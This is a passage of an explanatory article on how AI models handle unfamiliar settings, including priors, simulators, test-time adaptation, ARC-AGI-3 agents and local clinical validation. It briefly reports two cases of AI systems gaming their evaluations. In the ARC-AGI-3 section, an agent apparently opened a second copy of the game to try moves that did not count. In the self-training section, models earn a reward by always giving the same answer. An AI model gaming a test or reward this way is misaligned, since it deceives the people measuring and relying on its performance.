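where the sum runs over all the rules in the prior. This is the Bayesian prediction: each rule makes its own forecast, and the forecast counts in proportion to how probable the rule is after the labelled cases. Müller and colleagues proved that the network's average penalty is smallest when its output equals this prediction. In tests where they could calculate the exact answer, the two were almost indistinguishable.

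The same example shows why the network still needs labels at the place of use. With no labelled case, the right answer for a blue strip is 50%. One case raises it to 82%, and a second case that agrees raises it to 89%. The invented data sets only train the network to learn from a few labels. McDermott and colleagues explain that, unlike with most other foundation models, the user of a prior-fitted network specifies the task through the labelled pairs.

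TabPFN, the best-known network of this kind, works on tables such as patient records. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how its developers invented tables to train it. For each table, their program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, feeds random numbers in at the top and passes them along the arrows. Each arrow transforms the numbers, for example through a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise. The program then picks some points in the diagram as the table's columns and another as the answer to predict. It also deletes some values so that the network learns to handle gaps. The developers made about 100 million such tables and trained the network for two weeks on eight graphics cards. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of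 the strongest older methods after four hours of tuning.

The latest version of TabPFN, from September 2026, accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the company's models rank first on all seven benchmarks it used, including first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard comparison for tables. These benchmarks consist of real data, so training on invented tables has worked very well for ordinary prediction problems.

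The clinic's problem is different because its patients come from a new place. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 142 data sets, some of which required predictions for a group absent from the labelled rows, such as a new hospital or country. Foundation models, including an earlier version of TabPFN, did best on small tables and on tables whose test rows were a random sample, but they did worse than decision trees and conventional neural networks on new groups.

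Prior Labs responded by changing the prior so that some of the invented tables contain groups, and the network has to predict answers for a different group from the one that supplied the labels. TabPFN-3.5 then matched the best older methods on new groups in tables of up to 100,000 rows, though tuned neural networks still led when larger tables were included. This supports the view that knowledge can substitute for data, since the developers knew what kind of change to expect and built it into the invented tables. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because on some data sets Prior Labs gave TabPFN the group labels and departed slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure.

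*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) also found losses when nine such models were applied to new populations. It measured how often the models ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, and scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060. The fall was small when models given labelled data on voters from the rest of the United States predicted turnout in the South, and largest when they predicted lead poisoning in children from households at a different poverty level. This measure depends only on ranking, so it would not detect the clinic's problem, where a stated risk of 90% should be 32%.

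Older methods also still do better on some medical data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.819 and 0.792 on two sets of intensive-care records, while TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and 0.759. TabPFN-3 did slightly better on diabetes and heart disease data.

### When the truth is not in the prior

A prior-fitted network can be confidently wrong if its designers left the real rule out of the prior. Suppose the clinic's strips are right only 60% of the time, while every invented strip was right 90% of the time. The clinic confirms 20 diagnoses. In 12 cases the colour fits "blue means infected", and in 8 it fits the reverse. Each case that fits multiplies the odds by 9 and each that doesn't divides them by 9, so the network assigns odds of 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1 that blue means infected. It therefore gives the next patient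 with a blue strip a 90% chance of infection, when the true figure is 60%. Another 200 diagnoses in the same proportion would raise the odds further without correcting the 90% estimate. The designers could prevent this error by including strips of every accuracy in the prior, but only if they anticipated the problem.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) separates this prior error from two other kinds. Context error comes from having few labelled cases, and even a perfect Bayesian calculation would have it. Amortization error is the gap between that calculation and the network's output. More labels reduce context error and better training reduces amortization error, but only a better prior removes the error in the example.

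The formula above assumes that the new input x carries no information about the rule. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, show that common priors break this assumption. Suppose that in the invented data, clinics with many elderly patients use reversed strips more often. Given the patients' ages at such a clinic, the network will lean towards "reversed" before it gets a single label. This helps if the connection is real. But Kobialka and colleagues found that if the truth lies outside the prior, the network may favour rules that explain the inputs well but the answers badly.

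### A language from one book

The third way to use existing knowledge is to give the model a text to read. Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so models are unlikely to have learned it in pretraining. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a language model could translate it using a grammar book by the linguist Eline Visser. The model also had a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, according to *Cartridges* (2025), a later paper that used the same test.

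Tanzer and colleagues scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters it shared with a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

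Researchers then disagreed about which part of the book the models had learned from. The book explains, for example, that adding "-et" to "leng", the word for "village", gives "lenget", "villager". A Kalamang sentence follows the explanation, with its translation, "He gathered the village people." *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) separated the explanations from the translated sentences and found that nearly all the benefit came from the sentences. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites further work in which grammatical information didn't improve translation and asking models to reason step by step made it worse. On this account, the models had learned mostly from the book's translated sentences, which are labelled examples.

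*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models on translating between invented languages without examples. Models received a sentence in one language and the complete rules for turning it into another. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammar grew and the sentences got longer. The most common errors were using the wrong word, making one up and leaving a word untranslated. Many of these look like failures to find the right entry, which a simple dictionary program might prevent. Models can follow written rules precisely in other settings, as the recent proofs show, though a checker catches their mistakes in those proofs.

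Training may improve a model's ability to translate from reference material. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to teach models to use dictionary entries, translated sentences and grammar book excerpts in their prompts. The test languages, which included Kalamang, Wolof and Guarani, were "unseen" in the sense that this training contained no related languages. Wolof and Guarani both have Wikipedia editions and may have been in the models' pretraining data, so Kalamang is the more demanding test.

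For the clinic, a short rule such as "blue means healthy" is the easiest written knowledge to use. A long radiology manual is harder to use, and the Kalamang results suggest that its most valuable pages would be the ones showing X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, which are also labelled examples, taken from patients elsewhere.

### Standard physics and new physics

A simulator, a prior and a textbook all contain their makers' beliefs about the world, and training on a wrong belief can be worse than no training. Researchers call this negative transfer. In the notation used earlier, it means that

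R_Q(pretrained model) > R_Q(model trained from scratch)

so the model with earlier training makes more errors in the target environment than one that started fresh.

In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) looked for it in cosmology. They trained a network on 22,000 simulated universes that follow the standard model of cosmology. The network had to recover the five properties that the researchers had varied, such as the density of matter, from 79 numbers that describe how strongly matter clumps at different scales. They then trained it further on much smaller sets of universes with additional physics. One set, of 2,000 simulations, gave mass to neutrinos, particles that the first set had treated as massless. Others changed the law of gravity or the pattern of matter in the early universe. For comparison, they also trained networks on the new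 universes alone.

Pretraining usually helped. For universes with massive neutrinos, the pretrained network needed almost ten times fewer new simulations to reach the same total error. Pretraining on even 2,000 standard universes helped somewhat. But with a different summary of the matter, one more sensitive to neutrinos, pretraining made the network worse at estimating the mass of the neutrinos and the overall clumpiness of matter, especially when there were few new simulations. The total error across all properties still fell, which hid the worse estimates of these two.

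Clumpiness and neutrino mass have similar effects on the data, because heavier neutrinos smooth out matter at small scales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measurement equals the clumpiness minus a fifth of the neutrino mass. The neutrino mass is zero in every standard universe, so the network learns that the measurement equals the clumpiness. In a universe with a clumpiness of 0.8 and a neutrino mass of 0.5, the measurement is 0.7, so the network wrongly predicts a clumpiness of 0.7. To correct this, further training has to replace a rule that worked in 22,000 universes with one that uses other clues to separate the two properties. Krishnaraj and colleagues examined which inputs the network relied on and found a change of this kind. After the further training, it used the small scales partly for neutrino mass and relied more on large scales for clumpiness.

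The results also depended on how the researchers reused the network. The best design had spare outputs during the first stage, which the second stage could use for the new physics. The worst design kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a new final part. With the neutrino-sensitive summary, even its total error was higher than that of a network trained from scratch.

Negative transfer doesn't simply increase with the distance between two subjects. Mikuni, Elsharkawy and Nachman (2025) found in *OmniCosmos* that a model trained on particle collisions improved predictions about cosmology, including the speeds of galaxies. Collider physics is much further from massive neutrinos than standard cosmology is, but presumably it had not taught the model to misread the numbers that mattered. A simulator that is right about nearly everything can be more misleading than an unrelated one if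 it leaves out a cause whose effects look like those of another. For the clinic, old scars could be such a cause, because they can cast the same kind of shadow as pneumonia. If the simulated patients never have scars, the model will learn that every such shadow is pneumonia.

*Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy, which keeps the old network fixed, trains a second one beside it and uses both to produce the final answer. If the old features mislead, the new network can learn what they miss. In tests on images, text and tables, this protected the model against negative transfer. However, the second network needs labelled cases from the target environment, which the clinic does not have on its first morning.

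## The view that systems should learn after they arrive

The village clinic has no data until it opens, but after that every patient provides an example from the clinic itself, and one such example can be more useful than any number from elsewhere. A single confirmed diagnosis can show which brand of test strip the clinic bought, which a million photographs of the hospital's strips cannot. People who hold this view would put less effort into predicting what a new place will be like and more into building systems that learn this after they arrive. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* reports that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in August 2026 that AI's next leap will come from agents that keep learning from the world they operate in, not from more human-made data. Such a system could also adapt if the clinic later changed its supplier, whereas a fixed model would start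 to fail.

How well this works depends on what the system gets back from the place. At first the clinic offers only images without diagnoses.

### Learning from the model's own guesses

The oldest way to use unlabelled cases is self-training. The model labels the new cases itself, keeps the labels it gives with high confidence (say, above 90%), and trains on them as if a doctor had supplied them. Test-time adaptation does something similar while the model is in use. In 2021, Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced a widely used version, Tent, which adjusts the model so that its predictions on incoming cases become more certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives one of two answers the probability p, the entropy is

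H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero when the model is certain and highest when p is 50%.

Making a model's predictions more certain can also make them more accurate if people with pneumonia have similar images, healthy people have similar images, and few images fall in between. In that case, if a model's predictions are uncertain for many patients, its dividing line probably runs through one of the groups. Moving the line into the gap between the groups makes the predictions both more certain and more often right.

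An invented example shows one update. Suppose the model gives each image a score z and turns it into a probability of pneumonia, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the hospitals, people with pneumonia score 2 (a probability of 88%) and healthy people score −2 (12%). The clinic's portable machine makes paler images, which lowers every score by 1, so the sick now score 1 (73%) and the healthy −3 (5%). The program may adjust a single number, b, which it adds to every score. To reduce the average entropy, it takes the step

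b ← b + η × average of [z · p · (1 − p)]

where η sets the size of the step and z already includes b. Each sick patient contributes 1 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, and each healthy one −3 × 0.047 × 0.953 = −0.136. If there are equal numbers of both, the average is about 0.031. With η = 1, b rises from 0 to 0.031, and the estimated risk for a sick patient goes from 73.1% to 73.7%. Repeating the update moves the scores back to 2 and −2, where the contributions cancel. The program has corrected for the new machine without a single label.

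### How adaptation collapses

Now suppose the portable machine lowers every score by 1.8. The sick score 0.2 and the healthy −3.8, so the model still puts every patient on the right side of 50%. But the contributions are now 0.05 and −0.08, so b falls. Soon the sick have negative scores too, and from then on every patient's contribution lowers b further. The program turns a model that classified every patient correctly into one that gives every patient a near-zero probability of pneumonia. Entropy, which the program tracks, falls the whole time, so it doesn't reveal the failure.

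A rare disease can cause the same collapse even if the machine hasn't changed. If only 5% of the clinic's patients have pneumonia, there are 19 healthy patients for each sick one, and their combined effect lowers b from the start. The collapsed model would be right about 95% of patients but miss every case of pneumonia.

Real methods adjust thousands of numbers, but they can also end up giving every image the same label. In 2023, Niu and colleagues found that this was especially likely when images arrived a few at a time, came from mixed conditions or belonged mostly to a few classes. In the same year, Press and colleagues ran the leading methods for much longer than usual, and all but one eventually did worse than a model that had never adapted. Restoring the original model at regular intervals worked at least as well as the best of them, though each reset discards what the model has learned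 about the place.

Work from 2025 aims to stop rewarding models for false certainty. Zhang and colleagues represented the model's doubt about each prediction separately, so that adaptation makes it less confident on unreliable cases. Han and colleagues covered parts of each image and required the model to be less certain about the covered version than about the full one, a requirement that a model equally certain about everything would fail.

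Language models can train on their own guesses too. Zuo and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem many times, treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded the model for giving it. This roughly tripled a small model's accuracy on a set of competition problems. But Shafayat and colleagues (2025) found that training this way for long ends in a sudden collapse in performance, because a model can earn the reward by always giving the same answer, whether or not it is right.

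None of these remedies adds information about the correct answers, which unlabelled cases alone cannot determine, as the reversed test strips showed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, conclude that test-time adaptation is effective for mild shifts but cannot supply missing knowledge. They want a system to identify what is unfamiliar about a case, choose whether to adapt, look something up, use a tool or hand the case to a person, and then check the result. At the clinic, such a system might read the leaflet in the box of test strips instead of studying more strips.

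They admit that the formal part of this claim is true by design, since a system with a library can do whatever it could do without one, and sometimes more. The hard part is detecting that the model has failed. A collapsed model is certain about every patient, so a system that consults the leaflet only when the model is unsure would never use it.

### Games without instructions

A system that can act gets evidence that an observer doesn't, because it can try something and see what happens. ARC-AGI-3, the set of unexplained games from the first section, tests how efficiently AI systems do this. It has 135 games, some public and the rest wholly or partly secret, according to ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI needed compared with people who were new to the game. BestHub's *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score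 Below 0.4% on ARC‑AGI‑3* gives the formula as

score = min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

An AI that takes 100 actions where a human took 10 therefore scores 1%. An AI that presses keys at random until something works scores almost nothing, even if it eventually wins.

OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48%, so a score of 100% is well above average. Someone would score 48% by using about 44% more actions than the human baseline on every level.

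Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record in July with 7.8%, until Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra doubled the record again in September. ARC Prize announced its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 now leads among models run with the standard software, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first to reach 100% with a "provider adapter", which carries the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The table adds two figures from ARC Prize's *Results*.

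| Model | Month (2026) | Standard software | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

### Writing the rules as a program

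One successful method has the AI write a copy of the game. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, gave a coding agent (a language model that can write, edit and run programs) a folder with a few nearly empty Python files. The agent has to fill them with its current theory of the game. One part describes the state of the game, such as where the pieces are. Another predicts the next state, which Murphy (2026), in *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, writes for the general case as a function F giving

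P(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t)

or how likely each next state is, given the current state s_t and the action a_t. Further parts recognise when a level is complete and search for a series of actions that gets there.

The agent then works in a loop.

1. It takes some actions in the real game and records what appears on the screen.
2. It changes the program to account for what it saw.
3. A checking program replays every recorded action and reports any screen that the agent's program gets wrong.
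4. The agent simplifies its program, as long as the result still passes the check.
5. It searches inside the program for a plan that completes the level.
6. Another program carries out the plan in the real game, compares each screen with the prediction and stops at the first mismatch, which sends the agent back to step 2.

Step 4 matters because many programs can fit a handful of observations. Suppose the agent has moved a blue square right until a red cell in column 7 stopped it. "Nothing can pass column 7" and "red cells block movement" both fit every observation so far, but only the second works on the next level, where the red cells are somewhere else. The software repeatedly prompts Rodionov's agent to replace special cases with shared rules, but the agent doesn't measure simplicity.

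Step 5 saves actions because a computer can search for a plan in its own copy of the game, and only moves the agent plays in the real game count towards the score. With four keys, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible ten-move plans to search through.

With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58% on average, though the same model had scored about 0.4% with the standard software on the official test. With the older GPT-5.4, it completed 8 games and scored 41%. Results varied a lot from game to game, and GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on some. Rodionov developed the method mostly on a single public game and had not yet tested it on the secret ones.

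Newer models do part of this without being told to. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves.

### How much credit belongs to the model?

Several teams ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 public games with different software around the model. With the standard software, it scored 13.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. Schema, which is more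 elaborate software, reached 95.35% with the same model, according to its developers' announcement, which westurner quoted on a forum.

So the score rose sevenfold without any change to the model. NVIDIA (2026) likewise reports raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its agent system AVO. That comparison is probably less fair. The 100% is for the public games, while the 30% matches the model's official score on a partly secret set, which was harder for GPT-5.6 Sol.

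Other evidence favours the model. When both used Rodionov's software, the newer version of GPT scored 17 points higher than the older one. Under the standard software, which gives any model little help, the best score rose from below 1% to 81.2% in nine months. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which won a prize in June with a small model that writes its own Python, found that hand-made tools hurt performance and credited better underlying models. In a system built with Strands Agents, an open-source software kit for making AI agents, the model itself wrote many of the tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

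*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs offline on one graphics card and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Frieder declines to credit any single component for the result.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are open to all of a provider's customers, as long as testers report them along with the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* adds that he sees a parity problem when providers use different settings. That is a reason to keep the standard scores for comparing models. The scores with memory are the better guide to whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar place, since nobody would install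 a system that forgot its reasoning after every move.

The software around Rodionov's empty files is also built on the assumptions that the place has a state, that each action changes it according to fixed rules, and that a fairly short program can express those rules. These assumptions are certain to hold for ARC-AGI-3 because its games are programs. They may not hold for patients, since two people with the same X-ray and the same treatment can fare differently for reasons that the clinic's files don't record.

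### One demonstration

People often learn a task by watching someone do it, which is faster than trial and error and breaks fewer things. GEN-1.5, a robot model that the company Generalist released in August 2026, can do this to some extent. A person performs a task once, using a pair of handheld grippers with sensors, and the 3-to-12-second recording goes into the model's 30-second memory. The robot tries the task immediately, with no change to the model's weights.

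Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip, unscrewing a jar or taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of demonstrations (about 50) and ten small weight updates, the rate rose to 83%. The company had not trained the model to learn from demonstrations in this way and isn't sure why it can. One of its guesses is that physical work is repetitive, so the model learned to continue a pattern it has just observed. Demonstrations recorded in a simulator also worked, although the model had never trained on simulated data.

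In September, another company, Skild AI, released a model that also learns a new task from one video without retraining, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Skild AI utilise l'IA physique de NVIDIA pour apprendre de nouvelles tâches* (2026).

A demonstration contains much more information than an unlabelled image because it shows the right action. In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, Paxton (2026) argues that a demonstration can also be clearer than words. The instruction "Put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes, but a demonstration on the same robot shows exactly where.

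Still, ten seconds is too short to teach a robot how to grip. Generalist describes the process as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows", and the ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%. According to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, is cautiously optimistic but warns that success from one demonstration depends on how far the task is from the pretraining data. If the model had already handled thousands of similar zips, the demonstration mainly determined which of its skills it used.

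Generalist checked whether one surprising result had a precedent in its training data. A robot trained on demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush was given a dustpan, and it used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. A search of nearly 1.9 million pretraining scenes found nothing very similar. This is some evidence that the robot combined skills in a new way, though the search relied on written descriptions and may have missed a similar scene.

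At the clinic, a visiting radiologist could demonstrate the task by reading the first few X-rays aloud. A model that has already learned to tell scars from infections might need only a few such readings to pick up the local pattern, but a few would not be enough for a model that had never learned the difference.

### When trying things does harm

The game-playing results depend on agents being able to make mistakes with little penalty. If an agent makes a fatal move in ARC-AGI-3, it can restart the level with a reset, which uses one action, and Rodionov allowed up to 1,500 actions per level. Some agents also found a way to make mistakes that didn't count. In an early version of the test software, one apparently opened a second copy of the game and tried out moves there. Rodionov has since blocked this.

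A system that learns by trial and error in a clinic experiments on real patients. Suppose that 32% of patients with a shadow on their X-ray have pneumonia and the others have old scars, as in the earlier example. A system could learn to tell them apart by sending some of these patients home untreated and recording who gets worse. If it did this with 30 patients, about 10 would have untreated pneumonia. Giving all of them antibiotics would be safer but less informative, because a patient who is well two weeks later may have been cured or may never have had pneumonia. A second X-ray some weeks later would usually show which it was, since pneumonia clears and scars stay. This would avoid risking patients' health to get the information, but it costs money, requires a long drive and gives results slowly.

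Rare disasters are an even bigger problem for systems that learn after they arrive. A system controlling a power grid, for example, might have to learn by trial whether a new way of routing electricity is safe. To be 95% sure that the new routing causes a blackout less than once in 1,000 uses, the system would need about 3,000 uses without a blackout. If the true rate is one in 1,000, those 3,000 uses will cause three blackouts on average, each cutting power to hospitals and traffic lights.

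Rodionov argues that an agent in an unfamiliar place should test actions in its internal model first, because real ones may be irreversible. This protects against dangers that the agent has already met. But until someone steps on a deadly tile, a model that treats the tile as harmless fits every observation. It is also a shorter program than one with an extra rule about death, so an agent that prefers simple programs will favour it. In a game, the agent can correct the model after the first death, but on a power grid it would learn of the error only after the first blackout.

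Engineers could restrict the system to actions that it can undo, but it has not yet learned which actions those are. People who know the place would have to list them in advance, which again requires the written knowledge described in the previous section. A simulator would let the system fail safely, provided that its makers had included the deadly tile.

The clinic can also run the system without acting on its predictions. The nurse decides as usual, the model records a prediction for each patient, and the clinic adds confirmed diagnoses to the training data as they come back. This avoids experimenting on patients, but at ten diagnoses a week the model learns slowly, and only about patients whom the nurse chose to follow up. If she sends every patient with a faint shadow home and never hears from them again, the model will learn nothing about faint shadows, no matter how long it runs.

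## The view that a model must be tested locally before anyone relies on it

While the nurse makes every decision and the model only records its predictions, the clinic can use the confirmed diagnoses to count how often the model was wrong, as well as to train it. Some people think nobody should rely on a model in a new place until that count exists. They accept that broad pretraining, simulators or learning on arrival may produce a good model, but argue that none of these shows whether the model is good at this particular clinic.

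A model that has worked well elsewhere can still fail at the clinic, as the test strips showed, and nobody may notice. If the model misses a case of pneumonia, the patient goes home and may get worse somewhere else. The places least like the training data also tend to have the fewest records for checking a model and the fewest specialists to catch its mistakes. Their patients often can't get a second opinion. Even rich institutions have trouble exchanging models. Dwork and colleagues call this the Harvard-Stanford problem, in which a model developed at either place does worse at the other than the local model does.

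### The sepsis alarm

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. It developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

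In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which compared the scores from Epic's model with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations there. They measured the AUC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 it caught were cases where doctors had not already given antibiotics in time.

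The score was lower partly because the researchers measured accuracy differently, not only because the tool had moved to a new hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a stricter definition and ignored scores from after doctors had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The study is therefore weaker evidence about distribution shift, but it is still good evidence for local testing, because a hospital that runs its own test can choose which cases to count and which scores to include.

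Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the same model gave scores from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is about as good as claimed.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same four systems. But the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it doesn't show that the systems needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had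 to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's.

### Telling children from adults

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hundreds of research teams trained models to detect the disease or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed this work in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*. They found 2,212 papers, kept the 62 that were relevant and well enough documented, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

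The same flaws recurred across studies. The preprint of the review by Roberts and colleagues counted 61 studies, 16 of which took their comparison images from a collection of pneumonia patients aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Other teams used what the reviewers call "Frankenstein datasets", which combine older collections and can include the same image in both the training and the test data. Forty-seven studies tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but one of those teams had unknowingly tested on its own training data. The reviewers also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images entirely, and a model could still tell which collection an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92.

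A careful team could have avoided these mistakes of method, so they don't show that a well-made model would have failed in a new hospital. But a hospital choosing among these models could not have detected the problem from the reported accuracies, which ranged from 88% to 99% in the X-ray papers. The problem has also continued since the pandemic. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, an October 2026 review of 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, found no clearly identifiable independent test of any kind in 136 of them.

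A test at another hospital may not be enough either. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that a misleading clue can be present in both the training hospital and the test hospital. For example, when patients are too ill to stand, staff often X-ray them from the front instead of from behind. A model that has learned to use the angle as a clue could pass at every hospital that does this and then fail at the clinic, where the nurse takes every X-ray from the same angle.

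Testing a model elsewhere can also make it look worse than it is. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) re-examined a model's apparent failures at other hospitals by counting only patients who resembled those at the hospitals that developed it. A marked gap in performance remained at one hospital, but at others much of the apparent failure came from a different mix of patients. The usual test would therefore have understated how well the model worked for the patients it was built for.

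### Models that differ only by chance

The reversed test strips mislead a model because the hospital's data support a rule that is wrong at the clinic. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different danger, in which the training data may support many rules equally well, including one that would work at the clinic, and training picks one by chance. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the source but behave differently elsewhere.

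Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, an infected person infects β others a day at the start and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

so the first weeks of data reveal only this difference. Suppose the number grows at a rate of 0.2 a day. That fits β = 0.3 and D = 10, since 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and it fits β = 0.7 and D = 2 equally well, since 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. In the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second less than 5%. A program that fits the early data perfectly may return either answer, depending on the values it started from.

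Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random numbers. All of them classified about 76% of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and a model's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

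In one study, researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The models' AUCs varied more on this camera than on the standard test. Two of the models gave almost equally reliable probabilities on each of the four familiar cameras, but one was markedly more reliable than the other on the fifth, so a developer could not have identified the better model for that camera by testing only on the familiar ones.

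Broad pretraining improved accuracy on very low-contrast photographs, but results still varied from one model to the next. Thirty more classifiers started from one network that had already trained on about 300 million images. They averaged 46% accuracy on these photographs, against 9% for the 50 models without this pretraining. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs.

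### Sixteen correct answers in a row

Current language models are far more capable than those classifiers, but their scores can also hide failures on nearly identical cases. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and the questions in each family differ in details like names, order or layout. The researchers asked each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right, with four attempts at each of its four questions.

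The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% by the stricter measure. Part of this drop occurs because small chances of error add up over repeated tries. A model with a 99% chance of being right each time, independently, would get 16 answers in a row right only 85% of the time.

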